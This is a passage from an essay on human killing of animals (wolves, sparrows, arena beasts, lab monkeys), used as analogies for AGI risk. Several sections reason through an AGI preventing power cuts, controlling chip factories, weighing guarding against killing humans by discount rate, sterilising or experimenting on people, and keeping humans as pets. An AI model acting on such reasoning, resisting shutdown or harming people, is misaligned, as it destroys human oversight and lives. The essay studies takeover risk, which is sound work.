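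### Bounties, poison and salaried hunters

In 1281 Edward I commissioned Peter Corbet, a Shropshire landowner, to destroy the wolves in five counties of western England. England had few wolves left by 1500, if any, and the last ones in Scotland probably died about two centuries later. Because Britain is an island, wolves from abroad could not repopulate it.

English settlers took the practice to North America, where Massachusetts offered a wolf bounty in 1630. On the western plains, settlers shot most of the bison that wolves preyed on and grazed cattle on the same land, so the wolves ate cattle. Ranchers and professional "wolfers" laced carcasses with strychnine, which killed wolves and any other animals that ate the meat. Montana paid bounties on roughly 80,000 wolves between 1883 and 1918.

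Hunters paid by bounty have a reason to leave some breeding females alive, because the next year's pups will bring in more bounties, but hunters on a salary don't. The federal government began its own killing program in 1915, according to a campaign group's release on Common Dreams (2016). In the 1930s, Congress gave it broad authority to kill wildlife for private landowners, Michigan Public (2024) reports. By then, poison and traps had wiped out the wolves of Idaho and the rest of the US Rocky Mountains, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho officials say state's wolf population dropped by about 100 wolves*.

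### The thylacine

The thylacine was a striped marsupial predator in Tasmania, about as heavy as a medium-sized dog. A sheep company began paying for dead thylacines in 1830, and from 1888 the colonial government offered £1 for each adult. It had paid for 2,184 animals by 1909. The last known thylacine died in Hobart's zoo in September 1936, two months after Tasmania legally protected the species.

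The historian Robert Paddle has argued that sheep owners blamed thylacines for losses that dogs, thieves and poor management had caused. In 2011, Marie Attard and colleagues compared computer models of the thylacine's skull with those of two living relatives, and concluded that its jaws were poorly suited to prey as large as a sheep. If they are right, farmers helped to destroy a species that barely threatened their sheep. Settlers also cleared the thylacine's habitat and hunted its prey, so the bounty wasn't the only cause of its extinction.

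### Two billion sparrows

In 1955, Chinese farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Biologists objected because sparrows also eat the insects that damage crops. Insects make up as much as 70 to 80 percent of a fledgling's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi pointed out that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744 and had to import new ones after insects multiplied.

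The campaign went ahead in 1958. Millions of people smashed nests and eggs and beat pots and pans to keep the birds from resting until they died of exhaustion. When the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let people in to chase the sparrows hiding there, a crowd surrounded it and beat drums, and after two days the staff had to shovel away the dead birds. In two years, people killed about two billion sparrows.

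Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how killing sparrows affected harvests in the working paper *Campaigning for Extinction*. Nobody had counted sparrows county by county before the campaign, so they used ecological models to estimate how well each county suited the birds. Before 1958, farm output in better-suited counties had not differed from output elsewhere. Afterward, for each one-standard-deviation increase in suitability, the fall in yields was 5.3 percent larger for rice and 8.7 percent larger for wheat. Yields of sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts can't reach them, rose more in the counties that suited sparrows.

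The government expected the killing to increase harvests, so it demanded more grain from the counties that had lost the most. Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6 percent of the national fall in crop yields to the killing, along with nearly two million deaths. Estimates of deaths in the whole famine run from 16.5 to 45 million, so the sparrow campaign would account for 4 to 12 percent of them. The Great Leap Forward also disrupted farming in many other ways. The results held when Frank and colleagues controlled for some of these, such as steel production and the loss of livestock, but suitability is only a stand-in for the number of sparrows people killed.

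In 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. According to a Cato Institute research brief, China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, and rice and wheat yields had recovered by 1965. People stopped killing sparrows because they turned out to be useful, while rats, flies and mosquitoes stayed on the list. Usefulness can therefore protect an animal as well as expose it to exploitation.

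### Losses and kills today

The American program that began in 1915 is now Wildlife Services, a branch of the Department of Agriculture. In 2025 it killed 375,616 native animals, including 324 gray wolves, 61,266 coyotes, 391 black bears and 23,421 beavers. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against the killing, reported these figures in a release, *"Cyanide Bombs" Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026). With invasive species included, the total for 2024 was almost 2 million, according to QOSHE's *The US government killed nearly 2 million wild animals last year. Why?* (2025), compared with 3.2 million in 2015. The agency scares off far more animals than it kills, according to Torella's *The US government's war on wildlife explained in 3 charts* (2025).

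American farmers say coyotes kill 143,690 cattle, 118,032 sheep and 52,830 goats a year, according to *USDA Wildlife Services Post FY19 Data Reports*, published by APHIS, the agency that runs Wildlife Services. That is about five farm animals for every coyote Wildlife Services killed in 2025, though private hunters kill many more coyotes. Coyotes kill about 0.15 percent of the country's cattle but more than 2 percent of its sheep, a substantial loss for sheep farmers.

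Wolves do much less damage. Washington State had at least 270 wolves at the end of 2025, and they killed eight or nine calves and injured about ten that year, according to Gorge News Center's *Washington's wolf population increases 17% in 2025* (2026). The state killed four wolves for attacking livestock, and people killed two more that they caught attacking livestock. Ninety percent of packs had no known part in any attack, although most lived near livestock. The numbers of wolves and calves killed in Washington were fairly close, but the campaigns of the early twentieth century killed wolves whether or not they had attacked livestock.

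People who want a predator killed often pay little of the bill. Wildlife Services has a budget of around $286 million, which also covers keeping birds away from airports and vaccinating wildlife, according to Alabama Public Radio (2024). The Center for Biological Diversity argues that when taxpayers fund the killing, ranchers have little reason to avoid conflict, for example by removing dead livestock that attracts wolves. An AGI that controlled everything would have no taxpayers to fund its killing, so it should be less inclined to kill more than it had to.

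### Does killing predators protect livestock?

In *Predator control should not be a shot in the dark*, Treves, Krofel and McManus (2016) searched for sound tests of predator control on working farms in North America and Europe. They rejected 12 tests as flawed and accepted another 12.

| Method | Tests with fewer livestock losses | Tests with no effect | Tests with more losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
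| Killing predators | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Non-lethal methods | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the two successes, killing a male lynx saved 13 lambs and killing a female saved 2. But each lynx roams across several farms, so the average owner saved less than one lamb per lynx killed. In Slovenia, people killed about a quarter of the wolves every year for 11 years, with no detectable effect on later losses. The non-lethal methods that worked included guard dogs, night enclosures and fladry, a line of flags on a fence.

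Killing a predator can backfire. It may break up a pack or open a territory to smaller and more numerous predators, and coyotes often respond by having more pups. *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock may protect one farm* (Santiago-Avila, Cornman and Treves, 2018) found that neighboring farms in Michigan may suffer more attacks after a wolf is killed. Elbroch and Treves (2023) list several later studies in which killing carnivores seemed to increase the risk to the remaining livestock.

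Treves worked on all three of these papers, and none of the seven lethal tests in the 2016 review used random assignment to decide where to kill. But another team, Merz, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about hunting in *Elusive effects of legalized wolf hunting on human-wolf interactions* (2025), using data from the northwestern United States for 2005 to 2021. They found that each wolf killed saved about 0.07 cows, or one cow for every 14 wolves, according to Michigan Public's *New study raises questions about effectiveness of wolf hunting* (2025). Idaho has about 1,129 wolves and wants roughly 500. If the estimate held at that scale, killing the other 629 would save about 44 cattle, though keeping the population small might save more in later years.

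These studies mostly test killing some predators and leaving the rest. Extermination does stop the losses, because a country with no wolves loses no sheep to them. A superintelligence that wanted humans out of the way could kill all of them, so the failures of partial control are little evidence about whether killing would work for it.

### Interest, fear and hatred

People who acted only to protect their livestock would kill the predators responsible and stop when more killing was no longer worthwhile. Much of the killing went further. Theodore Roosevelt, who had been a rancher, called the wolf "the beast of waste and desolation". A Chinese poem called sparrows "criminals for thousands of years". That kind of language helps recruit people who have no livestock or crops to protect, such as the crowds who beat pans in Beijing.

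People also fear wolves more than the danger warrants. The Norwegian Institute for Nature Research counted 26 people killed by wolves worldwide between 2002 and 2020, and more than half had been bitten by rabid wolves.

Officials sometimes defend legal killing as a way to calm public anger. *Evaluating how lethal management affects poaching of Mexican wolves* reports that Wisconsin relaxed its rules on killing wolves seven times between 2003 and 2013, and that surveys found residents then became less tolerant of wolves and more willing to poach them. Wolf numbers in Wisconsin and Michigan also grew more slowly after such changes than legal killing could explain, which suggests hidden poaching, though other researchers have disputed that inference. If people do grow more hostile to animals they have permission to kill, hatred may partly result from the killing.

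An AGI without fear or anger wouldn't hate humans for having tried to switch it off. But the planners behind the sparrow campaign didn't need hatred to do enormous damage. VoxDev calls the campaign's logic "not irrational on its face", since sparrows do eat grain. Alaska kills predators for an equally unemotional reason, which is that wolves compete with hunters for meat. State law requires officials to reduce wolves and bears in most of the state so that hunters can take more moose and other hoofed animals, according to Ripple (2019).

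### Extinction on purpose

New Zealand plans to eradicate rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels by 2050, and in 2025 it added feral cats to the list. People brought all of these animals to the country, where they eat native birds that evolved without such predators. Possums also spread tuberculosis to cattle, but the program exists mainly to save wildlife. The program counts against premise 3, the claim that little harm occurs without material need, because New Zealanders are killing millions of animals out of affection for other species.

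Genetic engineering could extend such programs to entire species. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it instead of half. If 1 percent of the relevant gene copies in a population carried a perfect drive that did no harm, about 72 percent of copies would carry it seven generations later. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children, and the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* is one of its main carriers in Africa. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive that sterilizes females that have two copies had wiped out caged populations of this mosquito within 11 generations. Nobody has released mosquitoes with such a drive in the wild.

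*Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, examines what could justify the full extinction of a species. According to The Dairy Site's *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate invasive species like NWS* (2025), the paper considers this mosquito, invasive rodents and the New World screwworm, and concludes that deliberate extinction is acceptable only rarely. The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, where the larvae eat living flesh.

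The United States got rid of the screwworm in the twentieth century by releasing sterile males. Suppose an area has 1,000 fertile males and 1,000 females, and each female would normally produce five surviving daughters. If officials release 9,000 sterile males, nine out of ten females mate with one and have no young, so the next generation has 500 females instead of 5,000. If officials then release another 9,000 sterile males among the 500 fertile ones, the following generation has about 130 females. The fly has since spread north again. CBS News' *First case of New World screwworm in U.S. wildlife confirmed* reports that it reached a Texas calf in June 2026 and an elk on a Texas game ranch in the autumn.

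Most of the group behind the Science article supported driving the screwworm extinct but held that economic interest alone would not justify it, according to The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*. Kaebnick adds that each case should be judged separately and that decisions in favor of extinction would probably be very rare. The article also calls for involving local communities and the people most affected, Texas A&M University (2025) reports.

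This standard is much stricter than the one that governed the wolf bounties. Yet even an AGI that adopted it might notice how much suffering humans cause, especially on farms. Unlike screwworm larvae, which need flesh to survive, humans can live without factory farms, so the AGI would have more reason to change what humans do than to kill them.

### Where people let wolves live

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies that had exterminated predators to help some of those species recover. In 1995 and 1996, the government released Canadian wolves in Idaho and Yellowstone National Park. The Idaho population peaked at more than 1,650 around 2020 and has since declined because the state expanded hunting and trapping. Idaho officials say attacks on livestock are falling too.

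In 2020 Colorado voters approved the return of wolves by less than two percentage points, with much of the support coming from cities and suburbs. Most of those voters don't raise cattle. People seem to tolerate wolves best when the damage is small, somebody else bears it or pays for it, and a government is strong enough to restrain those who want the wolves dead. Even then, people may accept only a limited number of wolves. Idaho's goal would cut its wolf population by more than half, though the state isn't trying to exterminate them again.

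An AGI might similarly tolerate a human population small enough not to interfere with its plans. But Washington lets wolves live partly because people outside the ranching industry care about them, and if one AGI ruled the world, there might be no outside party with the power to object.

### Humans as an obstacle to an AGI

Humans could obstruct an AGI in several ways. They might switch it off, at least until it had copies and power stations that they couldn't reach. They might build a rival, which worries Soares most. They would also compete with it for electricity, as Alaskan wolves compete with hunters for moose. A Texas law of 2025 already lets grid operators cut power to large new data centers in an emergency so that homes can keep theirs. An AGI running in one of those data centers would have a reason to prevent such a cut.

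Wolves are a poor model for how to deal with this threat, because nobody can make an agreement with a wolf. Humans could promise not to build a rival and let the AGI inspect their laboratories. But no government can make that promise for eight billion people, and a single secret project could break the agreement. The AGI would also have to keep its side once it no longer feared humans, who might be unable to enforce the agreement, just as Californian Indians could do little when the US Senate rejected their treaties.

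But a strong AGI wouldn't have to rely on promises. Most people couldn't build a rival, just as most of Washington's wolf packs never attacked a cow. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, so the AGI could remove much of the danger by controlling those instead of watching everyone. Non-lethal methods often protect livestock better than killing does, and a superintelligence should be far better at keeping people out than a rancher is at keeping wolves out with a line of flags.

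Containment, though, would use resources every year, while killing would use them only once. Suppose guarding humans took 1 unit of resources a year and killing them took 30 units. An AGI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would treat guarding them forever as equivalent to using 20 units now, and would choose to guard. One that discounted by 1 percent would treat it as equivalent to 100 units and choose to kill, if it had no concern for humans at all. As in Christiano's argument, even a slight wish to keep humans alive could reverse that choice. The AGI could also prevent people from having children, much as officials stopped screwworms from reproducing, and be rid of humans in about a century without killing anyone.

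An AGI could also be wrong about what it would lose by killing humans. When China discovered that killing its sparrows was a mistake, it could import more from a neighbor, but an AGI that killed all humans would have no other population to import.

### The dispute over mosquitoes

In an online argument about whether an AGI would trade with humans, one participant imagined offering mosquitoes large amounts of stored blood if they never bit people again. Mosquitoes would get a reliable supply of food, and people would be free of bites and many tropical diseases. He blamed the lack of trade on poor communication rather than the difference in power, as Grace did with ants.

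A critic replied that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do it even if they could trade with the mosquitoes. The critic thought people hold back mainly because they have some love of nature, and that a superintelligence would have no such feeling for humans. The defender of trade answered that eradication would be extremely difficult and would damage the environment, while blood from cattle or pigs would be fairly easy to supply. Anyone who expects eradication to become cheaper has to explain why technology would not reduce the cost of stored blood just as fast.

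One possible explanation is that researchers would have to develop a gene drive only once, after which the mosquitoes would spread it themselves, whereas somebody would have to supply the mosquitoes with blood every year. A female takes roughly 2.5 milligrams of blood at a meal, so a billion of them feeding every three days would need about 300 tonnes a year. That is affordable, but gene drives could still be cheaper. The defender's argument about damage to the environment is stronger, since nobody can be sure what a species does until it is gone. Another participant suggested that humans might survive because they had some minor use of this kind to a superintelligence.

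The critic also thought the analogy failed because humans don't feed on an AGI the way mosquitoes feed on people. Mosquitoes could offer to stop biting, but humans would take up land, sunlight and a livable climate even if they did nothing hostile. An agreement not to attack the AGI would end the threat but not the competition for resources. The AGI would have to give up those resources permanently, and the critic believed that killing humans would take far fewer resources than they use.

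A deal that supplied mosquitoes with blood could also make the problem grow. A well-fed mosquito can lay a hundred or more eggs at a time, so a supply that satisfied this year's mosquitoes would soon be too small for their descendants. The deal would last only if the mosquitoes also agreed to limit their numbers, and an AGI that gave up land and sunlight to keep the peace with humans might ask the same of humans.

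## Harm for curiosity, sport and display

Roman officials paid hunters to bring in lions and other predators so that crowds could watch them die. The spectators didn't need the animals' meat, work or land. Such harm bears directly on premise 3 of the argument from need, the claim that little harm occurs without need. It is also the kind of harm that an AGI with human curiosity or vanity, but no human appetites, would be most likely to repeat.

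### Beast shows and baiting

The emperor Titus had 9,000 animals killed during the 100 days of games that opened the Colosseum in AD 80. Trajan later had about 11,000 killed in 120 days to celebrate a victory, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Roman Games*, which also describes an empire-wide animal trade involving hunters, trainers and shippers. Officials used the shows to display their wealth and generosity, and according to *Archaeology*, animals from distant places also showed how far Rome could reach. When Cicero governed a province in what is now Turkey, an ambitious friend repeatedly wrote to ask him for panthers.

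These numbers may be unreliable. Cassius Dio, who gives the figure for Titus, wrote more than a century after the event and warned elsewhere that people regularly inflated such totals to boast. He also reports that exactly 700 beasts died at a seven-day festival, 100 for each day. *Animal Supply*, a study of the ancient trade, finds that the surviving bones point to smaller numbers than the texts do, although archaeologists have found lion bones in the Colosseum's drains. But the arena totals leave out the animals that died in traps, cages and ships, and *Animal Supply* suggests there were many. If half of all captured animals died on the way, 9,000 deaths in the arena would mean 18,000 captured animals.

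People may have eaten some of the meat, though Nunc's *Did the Romans eat the animals slaughtered in the arena?* finds very little evidence either way. Even if Romans ate every carcass, getting beef would have taken far less effort than shipping lions from Africa.

The crowd at Pompey's games in 55 BC felt sorry for the elephants, and Cicero wrote that people sensed some fellowship between elephants and humans. Roman beast shows nevertheless continued for more than 500 years after that.

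In sixteenth-century London, people paid to watch mastiffs attack a bear chained to a stake. A good bear was expensive, so its owner usually stopped the fight before the dogs could kill it, so that the bear could fight again. A few bears became famous. The owners were making a living, but they could do so only because customers enjoyed the fights. An explanation of bear-baiting therefore has to account for the customers' enjoyment.

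Bull-baiting was easier to justify, because many people believed it made the beef more tender. Parliament narrowly rejected a ban in 1800, by 43 votes to 41. William Windham, the bill's leading opponent, complained that rich men who hunted for pleasure wanted to take away the amusements of the poor. Compassion led Parliament to ban baiting in 1835, but it allowed people to hunt foxes with hounds in England until 2005. Money and farming methods have made bird shooting much larger. British landowners now release roughly 40 million pheasants and partridges a year for people to shoot, far more animals than the bear gardens ever used.

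### Why hunters want the dangerous animal

In 2015 an American dentist killed a lion known as Cecil on a hunt in Zimbabwe that had reportedly cost him about $50,000. In *Why men trophy hunt*, Darimont, Codding and Hawkes (2017) suggest that hunters want such kills partly because they are costly. The paper draws on signaling theory, which holds that a display of some quality can be trusted if it is too costly for people who lack that quality to fake.

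Suppose a man gains 10 units of status by killing a lion with a spear. The danger and effort are equivalent to losing 6 units for a skilled hunter and 15 for a clumsy one. Only the skilled hunter benefits overall, so people who see the dead lion can infer that he is skilled. A tourist who kills a lion with a rifle and a guide's help shows little skill but reveals that he has money to spare.

The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes had already used this idea to explain hunting for food. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men who hunted large game brought home a kill on only about 3 percent of days, and they shared most of the meat. Smaller prey would have fed their own families more reliably. The Meriam, who live on islands between Australia and New Guinea, provide a cleaner comparison. Men, women and children all collect green turtles when the animals come ashore to lay eggs, but only men hunt them at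 sea, which means diving into dangerous water. Other people eat most of the catch from these hunts. Successful hunters win recognition, marry earlier and have more surviving children.

Other anthropologists think men hunt big animals mainly because the meat feeds their families and the people who share with them in return. That could be true of turtles and antelope, but it can't explain why people travel thousands of miles to shoot carnivores they won't eat and then pose for photographs with them. Darimont and colleagues admit, though, that nobody has shown what trophy hunters gain beyond status, or collected detailed data on whom they are trying to impress. Some may hunt because they enjoy it.

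If the signaling account is even partly right, need explains less of the harm to animals than we would infer from counting the animals people eat. People eat both the turtles caught on the beach and those hunted at sea, but on this account the men who hunt at sea also do it to impress others. The account doesn't apply to most killing today, because it happens out of sight on farms and fishing boats and so impresses nobody.

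The theory also implies that making trophy hunting less impressive would reduce it. Darimont and colleagues expect that hunters boasted less about lions on social media after the public outrage over Cecil. They think bans on importing lion remains have probably reduced demand, because hunters can't take their trophies home to display.

Money from hunting sometimes helps a species. Southern white rhinos recovered from fewer than 100 around 1900 to well over 10,000, partly because South African landowners could earn money from live rhinos, including by selling hunts. An AGI that prized humans as trophies might likewise keep plenty of them alive, though any individual could still be killed.

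### Feathers, skins and people on show

Around 1900, fashionable women in Europe and America wore the long plumes that egrets grow in the breeding season. The plumes sold for about $32 an ounce in 1903, when gold cost about $21. Hunters shot the adults at their nests, so the chicks usually starved. The zoologist William Hornaday reported that London dealers sold 48,240 ounces of heron plumes in 1902. He estimated that each ounce required four birds, which implies that hunters killed about 193,000 adults.

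The wish for status that led people to buy feathered hats later helped to end the trade. In 1896 two wealthy Boston women, Harriet Hemenway and Minna Hall, began persuading others in their social circle to stop wearing feathers. Laws followed, including a 1918 American ban on killing most native birds, and egrets recovered. An AGI that cared about its reputation could likewise be dangerous or kind, depending on what those around it admired.

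For centuries, sailors killed great auks, flightless seabirds of the North Atlantic, in huge numbers for meat, oil, bait and feathers. By the 1830s the bird was so rare that hunting it for food made no sense, but museums and private collectors wanted specimens. In June 1844, men who had rowed to the Icelandic island of Eldey to get birds for a dealer strangled the last reliably recorded breeding pair.

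Collectors can drive a species to extinction after it has become too rare to be worth hunting for food. Suppose a voyage costs £10 and the crew catches a tenth of the auks on an island. If a bird is worth a shilling (a twentieth of a pound) as food, the voyage loses money once there are fewer than 2,000 birds. If a collector pays £10 for a bird, the voyage breaks even with 10 birds left. And if the price doubles whenever the number of birds halves, a voyage that is profitable once will stay profitable until the birds are gone. Biologists call this feedback between rarity and price the anthropogenic Allee effect, and Darimont and colleagues warn that hunting for rare trophies can set it off.

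People have also put other people on display. Samuel Verner, an American, brought Ota Benga from the Congo for the 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis and took him to the Bronx Zoo two years later. In September 1906 the zoo exhibited him in its Monkey House with an orangutan. About 40,000 people came to the zoo on one Sunday. Black ministers protested, and the zoo gave him up within weeks. Benga killed himself in Virginia in 1916.

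Hornaday, the zoo's director, campaigned for egrets and helped save the American bison, but he defended the exhibit as educational. A humanlike AGI could be similarly inconsistent, working hard to save the human species while treating particular people as exhibits.

### From Hooke's dog to Harlow's monkeys

In 1664 the English scientist Robert Hooke cut open a living dog's chest to learn what breathing does, and kept the animal alive for more than an hour by pumping air into its lungs with bellows. He wrote to the chemist Robert Boyle that the experiment had tortured the dog, and that he would hardly be willing to repeat it unless someone found a way to make the animal insensible. Nobody did, and his compassion delayed him for three years, but in 1667 he repeated the experiment in front of the Royal Society. This time he kept the lungs full with a steady stream of air, and showed that the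 dog needed fresh air rather than the movement of its lungs.

Harry Harlow began his experiments on rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin because he was interested in why infants love their mothers. In the 1950s he gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire that provided milk and one covered in soft cloth. The infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, which contradicted the common theory that babies become attached to whoever feeds them.

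Harlow then raised monkeys from birth in complete isolation for three, six or twelve months. One of the six he isolated for three months refused to eat after its release and died, but the others in that group mostly recovered. Those isolated for a year hardly played, and the researchers had to separate them from normal monkeys that were attacking them. Around 1970 Harlow and his student Stephen Suomi also kept young monkeys in a steel chamber with sloping sides, designed to make them depressed.

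Harlow's defenders say that his work improved the care of children in orphanages and hospitals. It probably helped, though studies of children had already shown that they suffered when separated from their parents. Some of his later work aimed at treatment, and he and Suomi found that younger monkeys could draw isolated ones back into normal play. But in 1974 he told an interviewer that he cared only whether a monkey would produce something he could publish, and that he had no love for the animals. A wish for status may have motivated him as much as curiosity did.

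We can tell research meant to cure from research meant only to satisfy curiosity by asking whether the researchers would stop if they could get the cure another way. Vaccine makers in the 1950s used enormous numbers of monkeys because they grew poliovirus in monkey kidneys, and they needed far fewer once other methods were available. Finding a cure another way would not have given Hooke a reason to stop, because he wanted to know how breathing works.

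Many animal research projects are motivated partly by curiosity and partly by hope of a practical benefit. In 2017, about 45 percent of the uses of animals in European Union laboratories were for basic research, and about 23 percent each were for applied research and for tests that regulators required. Basic researchers often hope their work will lead to a cure, so at most about 45 percent of uses were purely for curiosity.

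Research for cures met something close to a strict need, and an AGI can't catch diseases such as polio. But a brain-like AGI might need to understand faults of its own, such as delusions or a loss of motivation. Scientists experiment on monkeys because monkeys resemble people, and the AGI might find that human brains resembled it more closely than anything else it could study, except copies of itself. The copies would be better subjects, so it would have reason to use humans only if it cared more about its copies than about humans.

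### How much harm this is

Fishing may be the largest source of harm for sport. The fisheries biologists Steven Cooke and Ian Cowx estimated in 2004 that recreational anglers catch about 47 billion fish a year and release about 30 billion of them. They extrapolated from Canadian data, so the figures could easily be much too high. A later review found that about 18 percent of released fish die on average. At that rate, about 5.4 billion fish a year would die after release without being used for food.

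The International Fund for Animal Welfare, which opposes trophy hunting, counted up to 1.7 million hunting trophies that crossed borders between 2004 and 2014, or roughly 170,000 a year. Applying the European share of laboratory animals used for basic research to the earlier estimate of 80 million animals in experiments gives 36 million used for basic research.

| Harm | Estimated deaths | Mainly for |
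| --- | --- | --- |
| Games that opened the Colosseum | 9,000 in 100 days | Spectacle and the emperor's status |
| Heron plumes sold in London | 193,000 adult birds in 1902 | Display |
| Trophies traded across borders | Up to 170,000 a year | Sport and status |
| Basic research | Up to 36 million a year | Curiosity, with some hope of cures |
| Fish that anglers release | Perhaps 5.4 billion a year | Sport |

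The three current items make up about 0.3 percent of the 1.65 trillion animals that people kill through exploitation each year. Without the fish, the share is about 0.002 percent. American slaughterhouses kill a million chickens in about an hour, possibly more animals than died in all the Roman Empire's arenas in a century. These totals support premise 1 very strongly.

They give much less support to premise 3. Wealth hasn't removed this harm, and often pays for it. Shipping lions to Rome was expensive, as is flying to Zimbabwe to shoot one, and rich countries do most of the world's animal experiments. Bear-baiting and the plume trade ended because people became unwilling to be seen enjoying them.

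Experiments use far fewer animals than farming does, but the same number of human victims would also be enormous for humanity. If an AGI killed 80 million humans a year in experiments done out of curiosity, as many as the animals we use in our own experiments, it would kill about 1 percent of us each year. Around 62 million people now die annually from all causes, so these experiments alone would more than double the death rate.

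### Would a curious AGI keep humans?

Elon Musk hopes that an AI's curiosity would protect humans. When he launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building an AI that was as curious and truthful as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity.

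The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Musk on this in February 2026. Patel accepted that humans might be more interesting than rocks, but doubted that they were more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI that wiped out humanity would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and would lose the chance to see how humans develop. Like Christiano's argument, this reply assumes that sparing humans requires so few resources that a slight reason is enough. Musk offered it as a matter of probability and said that he didn't expect humans to stay in control.

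Patel also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists had sought the truth about physics with great success. Their interest in the truth didn't make them kinder. Musk answered that people trapped in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that love of truth makes anyone kind.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise two objections to xAI's aim of building an AI that cares about truth above all else. First, they argue that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires its makers intend. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Second, they expect that a superintelligence with this goal would be lethal even if xAI succeeded in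 building it, because, like their AI that wants symmetry, it could get more of what it wanted without us.

They think people miss this because "truth" is such an attractive word. The online material for If Anyone Builds It compares Musk's hope to that of the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected an AI that valued simple explanations to love humans for being good at finding them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) fairly criticize Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence, but Musk's comparison of humans with rocks is no better supported. The record of how people have acted out of curiosity is better evidence than any of these comparisons, at least for a humanlike AGI, but that record is mixed.

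In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might dissect a few thousand people and run simulations of the rest. Interest also runs out, as when researchers built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen and, once they knew, went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that people seem more curious about conflict than harmony, at least in their fiction, so a curious AI might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope.

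Musk's best reply would be that some things can be studied only by leaving them alone, so an AI that wanted to know how human civilization develops would spoil the experiment by caging people. Jane Goodall studied wild chimpanzees by living near them at Gombe in Tanzania. But when polio broke out among them in 1966, she and her colleagues gave them vaccine hidden in bananas. A scientist who was only curious would have watched the disease spread. American government doctors did watch a disease progress in Tuskegee, Alabama, where from 1932 to 1972 they observed about 400 Black men with syphilis and kept them from getting penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

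*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that even an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of which information was worth having. This matters less for a humanlike AGI, since people who enjoy curiosity generally want to keep it. But an AGI that made the switch would study humans only as long as the information was useful, and would then have no more reason to preserve them than to preserve a book it had memorized.

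The effects of a wish for status would be harder to predict. An AGI would need an audience, presumably other AGIs, and a display that they would find hard to match. Killing humans would be too easy for a superintelligence to impress anyone, but collecting them might impress other AGIs because humans live on only one planet. An AGI could also show off by being generous, as billionaires do when they pay for museums. But leaving Earth alone might take only a billionth of its resources, which is too little to prove that it was rich.

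### Kept as pets

In an interview broadcast on October 20, 2026, Musk compared future humans to chimpanzees. He said that people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a superintelligence may have just as little interest in controlling people, according to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*. However, people hunt wild chimpanzees for meat and clear their forests, and the species is endangered. American laboratories also experimented on captive chimpanzees until the 2010s. In the same interview, Musk said he hoped AI would be nice to us, as Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports.

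Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Starting from this remark, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that being kept as pets would be a bad position for us even if the machines were neither cruel nor careless.

He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which developed from the republican tradition in political philosophy. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices whenever it likes, without having to take the other's interests into account. A kind owner may let a dog roam the whole house but can shut it in the garage at any moment, so the dog is dominated even if the owner never does this. A benevolent dictator's subjects are unfree for the same reason.

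Pettit argues that government interference, such as taxation, needn't be domination if citizens can contest the government's decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence might listen to human objections, but humans couldn't remove it if it ignored them. They would have a strong incentive to flatter it, much as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

Sparrow considers whether an AI could be guaranteed never to act against human interests. He argues that if the AI merely never wants to, people still live at its mercy, because it could harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the AI were unable to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that fixing its motives forever would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people. He concludes that if superintelligence is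 a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that could lead to it.

One can accept Sparrow's account of freedom and still think he gives freedom too much weight. Most people would rather be a well-treated pet than be dead, and some would give up much of their political freedom for a cure for cancer. He grants that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become pets, but insists that we should see the prospect as a threat.

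People also alter and harm pets they are fond of, without any ill will. Owners neuter most American dogs, and breeders have given pugs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. American shelters still kill hundreds of thousands of dogs and cats a year, many of them healthy animals that nobody adopted.

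## Experiments on harming others for little or no gain

The Londoners who paid to watch bear-baiting were there because they liked it, so the size of the crowd doesn't show how many other people would have hurt a bear given the chance. Experiments can give anyone who signs up or drives past a chance to do harm. They can also make the gain tiny or remove it, so they test premise 3 of the argument from need (that little harm occurs without need) more directly than history can.

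### Drivers who aim for turtles

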